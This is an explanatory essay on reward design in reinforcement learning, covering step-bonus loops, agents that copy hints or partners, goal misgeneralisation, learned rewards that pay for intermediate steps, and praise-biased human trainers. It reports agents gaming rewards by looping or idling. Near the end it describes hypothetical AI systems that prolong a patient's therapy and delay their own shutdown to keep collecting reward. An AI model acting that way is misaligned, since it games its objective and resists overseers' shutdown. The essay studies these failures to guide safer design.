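The added terms remove the reward for standing still and greatly reduce the reward for vibrating. The formula also has no separate completion reward to offset the reward from the loop. Whether a real robot could find two such poses depends on its camera and surroundings.

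The experiments suggest that the danger was modest to begin with. On a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the full system succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a version without the anti-idling terms. Successful runs took 167 steps on average without those terms and 158 with them. This looks like dawdling, since a robot stuck vibrating would have failed the task. One likely reason is that the trained network only corrects the large model, which keeps proposing movements towards the goal whatever reward the correction earns. Wu and colleagues advise raising the idling penalty if a policy learns to idle at a matching view. That is sensible, but someone has to notice the behaviour first, whereas the table takes a few minutes and needs no robot.

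### Making the goal the best place to stay

Another way to deal with loops is to give the agent more reward for staying at the goal than for looping elsewhere. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses fixed-length episodes that continue after the bicycle arrives. The agent earns a survival reward for staying on the trail and an exploration reward while it rides. Once it reaches the final zone, it earns a reward for standing there, and the maximum reward per step is higher for standing than for riding. Detouring or circling on the trail can therefore never earn as much as being at the goal, and arriving sooner increases the return. The agent learns to race without a reward for speed and without observing where the goal is.

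The comparison must still hold after discounting, though. The researchers use γ = 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. They acknowledge that the incentive to arrive early fades far from the goal and rely on the exploration reward to guide the bicycle over long distances.

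## Agents that copy the guidance signal

A designer who cannot measure an agent's progress, and so cannot reward it, can instead provide a *guidance signal*. This is a hint the agent can observe about what to do next, such as an arrow on the floor or a teacher's suggestion. To encourage the agent to follow the hint, the designer may add a small bonus, λ (lambda), for every action that agrees with it. The agent can then earn reward both by reaching the goal and by following the hint, and these conflict when the hint is wrong.

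### The price of a wrong arrow

Suppose an agent stands ten moves from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99. The only arrow is in the agent's cell and points directly away from the goal. The agent earns a bonus of 0.05 the first time it follows the arrow, and nothing for following it again. If it ignores the arrow, it reaches the goal on the tenth move, for a return of 0.99⁹, or 0.9135. If it follows the arrow, it has to walk back and reaches the goal on the twelfth move, which reduces the return from the goal to 0.99¹¹, or 0.8953. The bonus is larger than this loss of about 0.018, so an agent that has learned to maximize its total return will take the wrong step.

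In general, if the goal is n moves away and pays G, and obeying delays arrival by d moves, obeying wins when

λ > γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γᵈ)G

For a bonus of 0.05, this agent would accept a delay of four moves but not six. It would not follow an arrow into a pit, because it would lose the whole 0.9135. Mistakes also reduce the return less when the agent is farther from the goal. A hundred moves away, a two-move delay reduces it by only 0.007, so a bonus that is safe near the goal may be too large far from it, where the agent most needs directions.

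The problem gets worse when there are many arrows and the agent can earn the bonus repeatedly. In this row of cells, only the arrow in B is wrong.

```
A→  B←  C→  D→  G
```

An agent that follows every arrow moves back and forth between A and B. It earns 0.05 on each move, for a discounted return of 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. Walking from B to G returns only 1.08, including the two bonuses along the way. Even an agent at D, next to the goal, gets a higher return by turning back and joining the loop. The reward for following arrows acts like a step bonus here, and the break-even formula for step bonuses gives a largest safe λ of about 0.01.

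Correcting the arrow in B doesn't fully solve the problem, because the loop from Knox's first exercise remains. Repeatedly stepping back from D to C and collecting the bonus on each return is worth 2.49, while entering G is worth 1.05. A matching penalty of 0.05 for disobeying an arrow would remove that loop. But if the arrow in B is still wrong, the penalty makes the problem worse, because the agent then loses 0.05 when it stops moving back and forth between A and B.

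*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves that bonuses for particular actions can change the best policy even when the number of steps is limited. Its experiments reward only the quality of the finished task.

### "Whenever you are on a ladder, go up"

An agent can fall into such a loop without any explicit bonus. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. With the enemies removed, the agent learned a near-optimal policy without help. Learning got worse when the researchers gave it a rule to go up whenever it was on a ladder, even though the baby is at the top. The agent began climbing down the ladder so that it could climb up again, and got stuck doing this.

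The researchers hadn't paid the agent for going up. They had raised its estimate of how valuable going up was, its Q-value. In the paper's main method, the advised action's estimate must exceed that of every other action by at least a margin δ. If the ladder rule worked the same way, a short calculation explains the loop. Let V be the estimated value of being on the ladder, and suppose that some other action keeps the agent there and earns nothing. That action is worth γV, so the advised action must be worth at least γV + δ. Therefore

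V ≥ γV + δ, which gives V ≥ δ/(1 − γ)

With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the ladder's estimated value would rise to at least 5, and 5 is the return an agent would get from a bonus of 0.05 on every move. An agent at the top would then place a high value on stepping back onto the ladder.

The measured harm was smaller than the anecdote suggests. Golivand and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 write three rules for good play and checked how many the trained agent followed. The agent followed all three without advice and with the ladder rule alone. The count fell to two only when the ladder rule was combined with reward shaping.

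When the game included a monkey that could punch the kangaroo, the fixed rule did not help. The agent followed one of the four rules with or without it. When the researchers let the agent ask an expert for advice up to three times, in the situations where it was least certain what to do, it followed three of the four. It followed all four when the expert also pointed out which facts justified the advice. So advice that raises value estimates can help, but a rule that applies on every ladder gives the agent many more chances to exploit it.

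### Following a partner who is wrong

An agent can also learn to copy when agreement itself earns nothing, if copying always led to reward during training. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a DeepMind team trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The spheres had to be visited in a repeating order, which the agent wasn't told and which changed from task to task. Entering the right next sphere earned 1, and entering a wrong one lost 1. A scripted expert that knew the order travelled round the course too, vanishing and reappearing at random. The agent earned nothing for following it. (A separate part of the training did make the agent predict where its partner was, so that it would pay attention.)

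The expert was useful because guesses were usually wrong and wrong guesses brought penalties. With five spheres, a random order has a one in twelve chance of being right. Agents that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres altogether, another case of penalties making inaction attractive. With an expert present, the agent learned to follow it round the course and to continue on the same route after it vanished.

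Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 trials with each type of partner on courses with five spheres and various obstacles. According to their companion page, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent did about as well as the expert when paired with it. (The expert averages 23.5 points on flat courses of the same size without obstacles.) When paired with the anti-expert, the agent kept following it and ended with a heavily negative score, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

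The agent could have noticed the problem from its observations, which included its most recent reward. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert to the first wrong sphere, detected the penalty and begun to explore. But its partners in training had been near-perfect, so it had no practice at abandoning one. Following the partner had looked the same as visiting the spheres in the right order and had earned the same reward. Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

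*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post about the paper, describes how to tell goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward by checking what feedback the bad behaviour would have received in training. The agent that obeys a wrong arrow would have received a bonus of 0.05, so the designer needs to change the reward. The agent that follows the anti-expert would have received a penalty of 1 per wrong sphere, so the reward is already correct and the designer needs to change the training situations.

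The DeepMind team suggested training with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different aims. Shah and colleagues tested a similar remedy in CoinRun, a video game where the coin normally sits at the far right of each level. An agent trained on those levels learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the researchers varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. This result is encouraging, but moving a coin is much easier than anticipating every way a partner could be wrong.

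### Changing the hint to see what the agent does

An agent that seeks the goal and one that copies the hint behave alike while the hint is right, so a tester has to change the hint to tell them apart. The tester should also turn off training and score the agent by the true reward, with no bonus for agreeing with the hint. The table shows the results to expect from three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Hint removed | Hint reversed | Hint randomised |
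|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hint | No change | No change | No change |
| Always obeys it | Has no direction | Moves away from the goal | Wanders |
| Uses it but checks the reward | Slows down | Recovers after some mistakes | Stops relying on it |

Randomising the arrows also gives a simple measure of copying. If a tester draws a new arrow at random before every move, an agent that ignores the arrows will still match about one in four by chance. A much higher rate means the agent is copying. An agent that always followed the arrows would, on average, reach the goal no sooner than one moving at random.

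To measure dependence on the expert, the DeepMind team compared the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, present for the first half and absent:

dependence = ½ × (full − alone)/expert + ½ × (half − alone)/expert

Here *expert* is the expert's own score. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0, because its three scores are similar. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but can do nothing alone gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and one that follows perfectly and remembers the route gets 1.

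During training on a small, flat course with four spheres, this measure rose to 0.75, then to nearly 1, then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. Copying can therefore be temporary: the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert. The team wanted an agent that learns from others, so in later runs they made the tasks progressively harder, which kept it useful to follow the expert. Shah and colleagues tested an agent trained this way.

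That agent also shows why removing the hint isn't a sufficient test. It would have passed, because it could carry on alone after a correct demonstration. But the 2023 journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, reports that after a wrong demonstration, it also repeated the wrong route alone. In another test, the expert demonstrated one of two equally good directions round the course. Over 1,000 trials, every lap the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. This shows that the agent copied, but only the wrong demonstrations show that it kept copying when doing so reduced its reward.

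Testers can also remove the goal and leave the cue in place. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the original CoinRun agent scored almost the same as before. It had apparently been running into coins by accident on its way to the end of the level.

### Hints for language models

Researchers who train language models on hard problems often add hints, such as part of a solution, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The model must later work without them. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a measure of how much a model relies on a hint. For each correct solution the model writes with the hint, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely that solution is with the hint than without it. The average, ρ, satisfies

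ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL

where p_h and p are the chances of success with and without the hint. The KL term measures how far the hint changes which correct solutions the model writes, and it is never negative. It follows that p is at least p_h × e^(−ρ). If a model solves a problem 80% of the time with a hint and ρ is 0.5, it must solve the problem at least 49% of the time without one. If ρ is 3, the guarantee falls to 4%, though the model may do better than that. The bound covers missing hints and gives no assurance about wrong ones.

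When models rely on hints, training can look more successful than it is. *ADHint* (2025) describes models that earned high rewards during heavily hinted training but did not improve correspondingly on benchmarks. The problem was worse with a data set whose hints averaged about 3,100 tokens (word fragments), while the models usually wrote only 400 to 500.

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. When researchers corrupted the hints to mislead the model, scores fell by at most 3.9 points on AIME24 and 2.7 on MATH500, two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers say the drops were small because the reward depended only on the final answer, so following a bad hint earned nothing, and because the hints gave intermediate steps instead of whole solutions.

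They also found that gradually withdrawing the hints gave an average score of 62.6, against 60.8 for keeping them fixed. They take this as evidence that training did not make the model dependent on hints. The result seems to fit mild dependence at least as well, since the models that kept their hints throughout training did worse without them.

A designer can also penalise copying directly. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses questions with a cue that points to one of the answers. The model earns a reward for any correct answer. When the cue is wrong, it also earns a bonus for answering correctly and a penalty for choosing the cued answer. When the cue is right, agreeing with it earns nothing extra. The paper concludes that the best policy must ignore the cue.

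That conclusion depends on how often the cue is wrong in training. Suppose the reward, the bonus and the penalty are all 1, and the model answers half the questions correctly on its own. If the cue is right 90% of the time, always following it earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per question on average, while answering independently earns at most 0.55. If the cue is right only half the time, following it earns 0 and answering independently earns at least 0.5. So the designer must also include enough wrong cues, much as the partner-following agent needed some bad partners.

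### Rewarding obedience, then taking the advice away

An agent sometimes has to learn what advice means before it can use it. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) therefore reward obedience deliberately, but only in a preliminary phase. The agent practises on simple tasks and earns reward both for following a coach's advice and for completing the task. The advice might be the next action to take, coordinates to head for or a sentence such as "Open the blue door". The agent learns to follow advice quickly because obeying a simple instruction is much easier than finishing a whole task.

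Once the agent can follow simple directions, it can learn more abstract kinds of advice without trial and error. The coach uses the simple directions to guide it through tasks and records what the abstract advice would have been. The agent then learns to associate that advice with the actions it took.

In the next phase, the coach guides the agent through a new task, and the researchers use the recorded situations and actions to train a second policy. This policy receives the situation and the task but no advice, and it learns to give high probability to the actions the guided agent took. Watkins and colleagues call this step *advice distillation*. In the final test, the agent has no coach. They report that agents learned new tasks across puzzles, mazes and simulated walking with a twentieth of the human supervision that simple reinforcement-learning methods needed.

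The second policy receives no hints when it is in use, so a wrong hint can't mislead it then, but it can still learn the coach's mistakes from the recordings. If the coach occasionally sends the agent the wrong way at a junction, the correct move will still be the most common one in the recordings, and the second policy will probably learn it. If the coach always makes the same mistake there, the second policy will learn that mistake, and this phase has no reward that could correct it.

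### Guidance that pays nothing

When the agent can already act on a hint, the designer can use the hint to guide exploration and leave the reward unchanged. Suppose every arrow on the small board from the first section is correct, and the agent follows the arrow with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves at random. Each move then agrees with the arrow 85% of the time, so the agent's chance of reaching G within eight moves is at least 0.85⁸, or 27%. Random play succeeds about once in 6,550 episodes.

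Q-learning suits this approach because its update uses the highest entry for the next cell, whichever move the agent makes there. The arrows affect how often the agent updates each entry, but they don't change the value of a move. A wrong arrow wastes training time, but the agent earns no reward for following it. If the agent keeps trying every move, it can still learn the best route, and the designer can then remove the arrows.

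But bad guidance can waste a lot of time. If every arrow on the board pointed the wrong way, the same agent would have less than a one in a hundred million chance of reaching G in eight moves, far worse than with no arrows. The designer should therefore make the agent less likely to follow the guidance as training goes on. Golivand and colleagues' method includes this option.

Recent evidence suggests that agents can often recover from poor advice that affects only how they start. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) describes language models whose advice made an agent alternate between the same few actions or walk in circles. The researchers wrote good and bad advice by hand for three grid tasks and used it to start agents off. The worst advice was based only on the cell directly ahead, and could lead an agent to try to open a door before fetching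 the key. In two of the three tasks, agents reached similar returns within a million steps whichever advice they started with.

An agent may copy guidance even when it gets no reward for doing so, as the partner-following agent did. If the hint is visible throughout training and always right, the agent may come to depend on it. The DeepMind team point out that this can't happen when an agent sees everything that determines its reward and learns a separate value for each situation, because the hint adds no information. Most practical agents see only part of their surroundings and generalise between situations, so their designers should hide the hint from the final policy or withdraw it during training. The team cite a study by Borsa and colleagues (2017), in which an agent first learned to follow an expert through a maze. As the researchers phased out the expert, the agent learned to solve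 the maze alone.

If an agent can already follow hints, it seems better by default to phase them out during training and give no reward for following them, since a wrong hint then can't make a wrong action the most rewarding one. A bonus for following hints is easier to justify when the agent must first learn what they mean, as in advice distillation, where the bonus ends before the agent learns the real task. Designers who want to keep rewarding the agent for following advice can convert the advice into potential-based shaping, which a later section explains.

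## Rewarding a step on the way: when the agent stops there

A designer may also reward the agent for reaching an intermediate step, such as a ladder that leads to a key. If the agent can stay there and keep collecting the reward, the reward acts as a step bonus available in only one place. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can lead an agent to the worst result the task allows.

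### A goal that is slow to reach again

Their example has three states, shown here with the true reward for each step spent in them.

```
common state (0)  →  intermediate state (−1)  →  goal (M)  →  back to the common state
```

Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε (epsilon), so leaving takes 1/ε steps on average. At the intermediate state, the agent can either stay, for a reward of −1 per step, or move on to the goal. At the goal, it receives a reward of M and returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the agent's score is its average reward per step.

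Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/30. A round trip takes 32 steps on average, 30 of them in the common state, and earns a true reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.59 per step. An agent that stops at the intermediate state averages −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 1 at the intermediate state because that state lies on the way to the goal. The round trip then earns 21, or 0.66 per step, while staying at the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises this reward will walk to the intermediate state and stay there.

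With ε = 1/15, the same mistake does no harm. The round trip takes only 17 steps, so it earns 1.24 per step and the agent moves on. In general, if the mistaken reward is x and the average wait in the common state is L steps, a round trip earns x + M in L + 2 steps. Staying for that long earns x(L + 2), so staying wins when

x(L + 1) > M

With x = 1 and M = 20, the agent stops if the average wait is longer than 19 steps.

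Raising M can make the agent continue to the goal. If the wait is 30 steps and x stays at 1, any M above 31 is enough. But a designer who rewards the intermediate state because it leads to the goal will probably raise x along with M.

### Mixing reward with value

The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. That total is infinite in an endless task, so Marklund and colleagues count only the amount by which future rewards exceed the best policy's average. With ε = 1/30, an agent at the intermediate state has avoided a 30-step wait, and each step is worth 0.594 on average. The intermediate state's value is therefore about 17.8 (30 × 0.594) higher than the common state's, while the goal's value is 19.4 higher than the common state's. The intermediate state has the lowest reward of the three, but its value is nearly as high as the goal's.

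A reward function *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r̂ is the mistaken reward, r is the true reward and V is the value. The *degree of conflation*, β (beta), is above 0 and at most 1. The positive constant c allows for a change of scale, and the constant k allows for a shift, which is harmless here because the task never ends. The table sets the common state to zero in each row.

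| | Common | Intermediate | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| Mixture with β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.88 | 19.9 |

With this mixture, staying at the intermediate state earns 0.88 per step and the round trip earns 0.65, so a degree of 0.1 is enough to make the agent stop there. The two earn the same at a degree of about 0.087. The mistaken reward of 1 corresponds to a degree of about 0.106.

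Raising M makes the agent give up more true reward if β stays the same. With M = 200 and β = 0.1, the mixture gives the intermediate state a reward of about 17.8. Staying there then earns the agent 17.8 per step, compared with 6.8 for the round trip, so it stays and gives up a true average of 6.2 instead of 0.59.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the average mistaken reward has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

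The proof uses a goal reward above 9/β² and an ε below β/3. For β = 0.1, that goal reward is above 900, although the table shows the same failure with a goal reward of 20. For any given goal reward M, some conflation is still safe. If β is at most 1/M, the mixture never gives the intermediate state a higher reward than the common state, so the agent has no reason to stop there. With M = 20, a β of 0.05 or less is safe however long the wait.

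### When to expect the problem

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the example so sensitive. The agent can revisit the highly rewarded state only rarely, and it can often occupy another state that has a high value but a true reward well below average. The lagoon in CoastRunners, where targets reappear, also let an agent keep collecting rewards. If the agent could collect the intermediate reward only once per round trip, it would gain nothing by waiting.

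The researchers expect these conditions to matter in more complex environments, but the theorem covers only the three-state example. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

The theorem also uses average reward, while most of the agents described so far discount later rewards. In the example with M = 20, ε = 1/30 and a mistaken reward of 1, an agent that has just reached the intermediate state still stops there at γ = 0.99, because staying returns 100 and moving on returns about 84. At γ = 0.9, it moves on, because staying returns 10 and moving on returns about 23. The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.98. Below that, it takes the 20 because it gives little weight to the long wait afterwards.

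### How learned rewards come to pay for means

The designer in the example could fix the problem by changing 1 back to −1. Such a problem is harder to fix when the reward function comes from human choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The method assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, counting only rewards earned inside the clip.

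When people compare clips of an agent, they probably also consider what will happen next. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either of two clips, both have a total reward of 0. Under the standard assumption that people judge clips by total reward, they would be indifferent between the two, but in reality they would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

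Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model in which a person scores a clip of an agent's behavior by adding the rewards in it to the value of the state where it ends. In chess, someone who cares only about winning may still prefer a clip that ends with the opponent's queen captured, because the capture makes a win more likely. If a program treats that choice as evidence about reward alone, it can learn to reward capturing queens.

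Theorem 2 in the later paper gives a case where the program learns only value. Suppose each pair of clips shows two single moves from the same state, one ending in state A and the other in state B. Both clips include the same reward for the starting state, which cancels, so the person's preference depends on

V(A) − V(B)

The standard method models the same choices using the difference in reward, r̂(A) − r̂(B). With unlimited data, it can match the person's choices only if these differences equal the differences in value. If the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

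In the three-state example, that reward makes the agent stop even with the shorter wait of 15 steps. Staying at the intermediate state earns 16.8 per step, while the round trip earns only 2.1. Theorem 3 proves that this happens whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/30, the right-hand side is about 1.04. Going to the goal is worthwhile under the true reward whenever M is above 1, so the learned reward stops the agent in nearly every such case. The proof assumes single-move clips, but Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, with the same severe result.

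### A more hopeful result

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. They assume that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how much worse each move is than the best one available. A program that applies the standard method to such choices learns the *optimal advantage*:

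A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, as in Q-learning. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. At the intermediate state with M = 20 and ε = 1/30, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1.59, so the agent moves on.

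The two results are more similar than they look, because both models of choice predict the same preference if two clips start in the same state and involve no chance. The important difference is what the learned reward can depend on. In Theorem 2 it depends only on the state, so it can't reward an agent for arriving at a ladder without also rewarding it for staying there. An advantage also depends on the action, so it can be different for staying on the ladder and for climbing off towards the key.

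But learned advantages contain errors. Knox and colleagues find that these errors can change the agent's behaviour when the best action in some state has a learned score other than 0. They also find that the harm depends on the total reward around loops, so the loop test from an earlier section applies to learned rewards too.

### On the ladder and below the window

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. A neural network learned a reward function from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds, and the agent trained on that reward while new comparisons kept coming in. The researchers also froze reward functions from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch.

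In three games, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward function was still being updated. As training went on, their learned reward rose while their game score fell sharply.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to get a key. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, drawing on a video released with the study, report that the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In the conference version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), they add that the learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder.

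They explain that the agent can return to the top rung at any time, whereas completing the level ends the game and all further reward. This doesn't quite match the training setup of Ibarz and colleagues, who hid the ends of games from the agent so that one game followed another in a single long run. The agent could therefore earn the later rewards again, but only by playing through a new game, which makes the setting more like the three-state example with its slow common state.

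In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping towards the suspect and missing. Marklund and colleagues take the jumps as a sign that the learned reward included some credit for almost catching the suspect. They regard this as a separate problem from conflation.

These agents are weaker evidence for Theorem 2 than they first appear, because people probably didn't make the choices behind the frozen reward functions. In most of the experiments, a program compared the clips by their game scores. The program doesn't look ahead, so the theorem's explanation would not apply to its choices.

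Ibarz and colleagues instead point to imprecise timing. A comparison records which clip was better, but not which moment made it better. If clips in which the agent gets the key usually also show the ladder, the network may learn to assign some of the reward to the ladder. The resulting reward still favors a step on the way to the goal, but for a different reason.

The study also used human judges, whose choices fit the theorem's explanation better. The researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the judges favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In games that require exploration, the judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

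Comparisons also give little information about the size of a reward. Ibarz and colleagues note that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The learned reward for reaching the goal could therefore be too low. In the three-state example with ε = 1/30, if the network learned a goal reward of 10 instead of 20, the intermediate reward needed to stop the agent would fall from about 0.65 to about 0.32.

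### A therapist and an off switch

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for longer and longer periods. Its reward function is based on choices between transcripts of therapy sessions, so it rewards short periods of resistance as well as cures. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the therapist earns no further reward. It could earn more by repeatedly asking for one minute of resistance than by curing the patient.

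This argument no longer applies if a new patient arrives immediately after a cure, because the therapist can soon earn the reward for a cure again, so the first of the two conditions fails. The problem is more likely if training counts only the reward from one patient and sets no limit on the number of sessions.

In the second case, a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the system's reward function gives it some reward for each step towards shutting down. It can't earn any more once it has shut down, so it may earn more by continuing to take preparatory steps without finishing. In Marklund and colleagues' account, the system stays on to collect these rewards, which makes self-preservation a means, although they describe the system as treating it as an end in itself.

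### Learning the two parts separately

Since people's choices reflect both reward and value, Marklund and Van Roy suggest learning a separate function for each and training the agent only on the reward. They tested this on a grid of 25 cells with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on the other corners. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

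Learning was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state. The value of the final state then appears in both scores and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. For the ladder, this would mean comparing a clip in which the agent has just reached the top rung with one in which it has been waiting there.

The method also works if people judge each clip only by the rewards in it, since the learned values can then all be zero. It can fail if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about how the environment works.

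Ibarz and colleagues found a simpler safeguard: they kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. When an agent begins to exploit the learned reward, the judge sees clips of the new behaviour and can rank them lower. The researchers saw temporary drops in performance with this method, but persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward function.

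## When people hand out the rewards

People can also reward an agent directly. A trainer watches it act and presses one key for praise and another for blame. The program turns each press into a number, usually 1 or −1. The trainer doesn't need programming skill or a formula for progress. But if the agent treats those numbers as reward to accumulate, the trainer has to avoid creating positive cycles, which are loops of moves that produce a net gain in reward.

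*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes a loop in which the trainer's feedback averages 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that repeats the loop forever gets a discounted return of 0.5/0.01 = 50. (The paper gives this sum as 100, which Knox and Stone correct in a later paper.) If each press of the praise key gives a reward of 1, the trainer would have to press it more than 50 times when the agent reached the goal to make finishing the better choice.

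A trainer could prevent this by blaming every step back as strongly as they praise every step forward. Few people do.

### More praise than blame

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and 1 with a slider. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most people (16 of the 18, according to Knox and Stone) already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. This counted against the researchers' first suspicion, that people were giving more praise as Sophie improved.

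Knox and Stone found the same bias toward praise in data from 27 people who had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained them to drive a simulated car. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than blame even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

Some of Sophie's teachers said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have stopped giving negative feedback because the robot showed no immediate reaction to it. Fifteen of the 18 people also rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to suggest what to pick up next rather than to judge what the robot had done. The learning algorithm counted this as a reward for the robot's current situation, so the robot could learn to value standing in front of the shelf.

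A robot's looks may also affect how people reward it. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm that failed half the time. People gave 1.71 times as much praise as blame when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 times as much when it had large, low-set eyes. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

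### Nineteen trainers and a car between two hills

To find out what this bias does to an agent, Knox and Stone used feedback from the 19 people who had trained the car. In this task, called mountain car, the car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. The trainers had used TAMER, a method that learns to predict how much reward the trainer will give for each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. TAMER ignores all later rewards, so its discount factor is effectively 0.

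Knox and Stone froze the 19 sets of predictions and used each as the reward function for a standard reinforcement-learning agent. They tried 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top.

At γ = 1, all 19 reward functions led to the worst possible performance, with the car still short of the top after 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each kept driving around the same circuit.

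The agents at γ = 1 drove well for anywhere from a few episodes to many, but their performance then collapsed quickly as training continued. A trainer who stopped watching before the collapse would have thought the agent had learned the task.

The experiment has one clear weakness, which Knox and Stone acknowledge. The 19 people had trained an agent that responded only to immediate reward, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that looked ahead.

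### Trainers who could see the problem

In their second experiment, Knox and Stone had people train the same agent that was being tested. They recruited 42 people online to teach a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 cells, in which the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot replanned about 40 times per move, so it stayed close to the best behaviour for the feedback it had received so far. Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves.

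The robots did steadily worse as the discount factor rose. The difference in performance between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not, and each group had only seven to ten people.

The trainers did adapt. At γ = 0, all of them gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and above most gave more blame. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. Within each group, the robots that never reached the goal had the trainers with the highest ratios of praise to blame.

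Adapting usually wasn't enough to remove the loops. After training, 35 of the 42 reward functions still contained at least one positive cycle, including half of those from people who gave mostly blame. The trainers who avoided these cycles all gave less than 0.63 units of praise per unit of blame.

A trainer could go further and give nothing but blame, which would hurry the robot to the goal. But like any step penalty, constant blame would also drive the robot into a pit if one were nearer than the goal.

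### When the task doesn't end

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried another way to let the robot keep receiving praise after it reached the goal. When it got there, they moved it back to the start and let it count the rewards that followed as consequences of its earlier moves.

This worked well in the same maze. With 107 trainers, the robots at γ = 0.99 reached the goal five times more often than any other group, though the differences between discount factors below 1 were small enough to be due to chance. Praise also stopped doing harm, and in the groups with γ up to 0.9, the robots that did best now had trainers who gave proportionally more of it.

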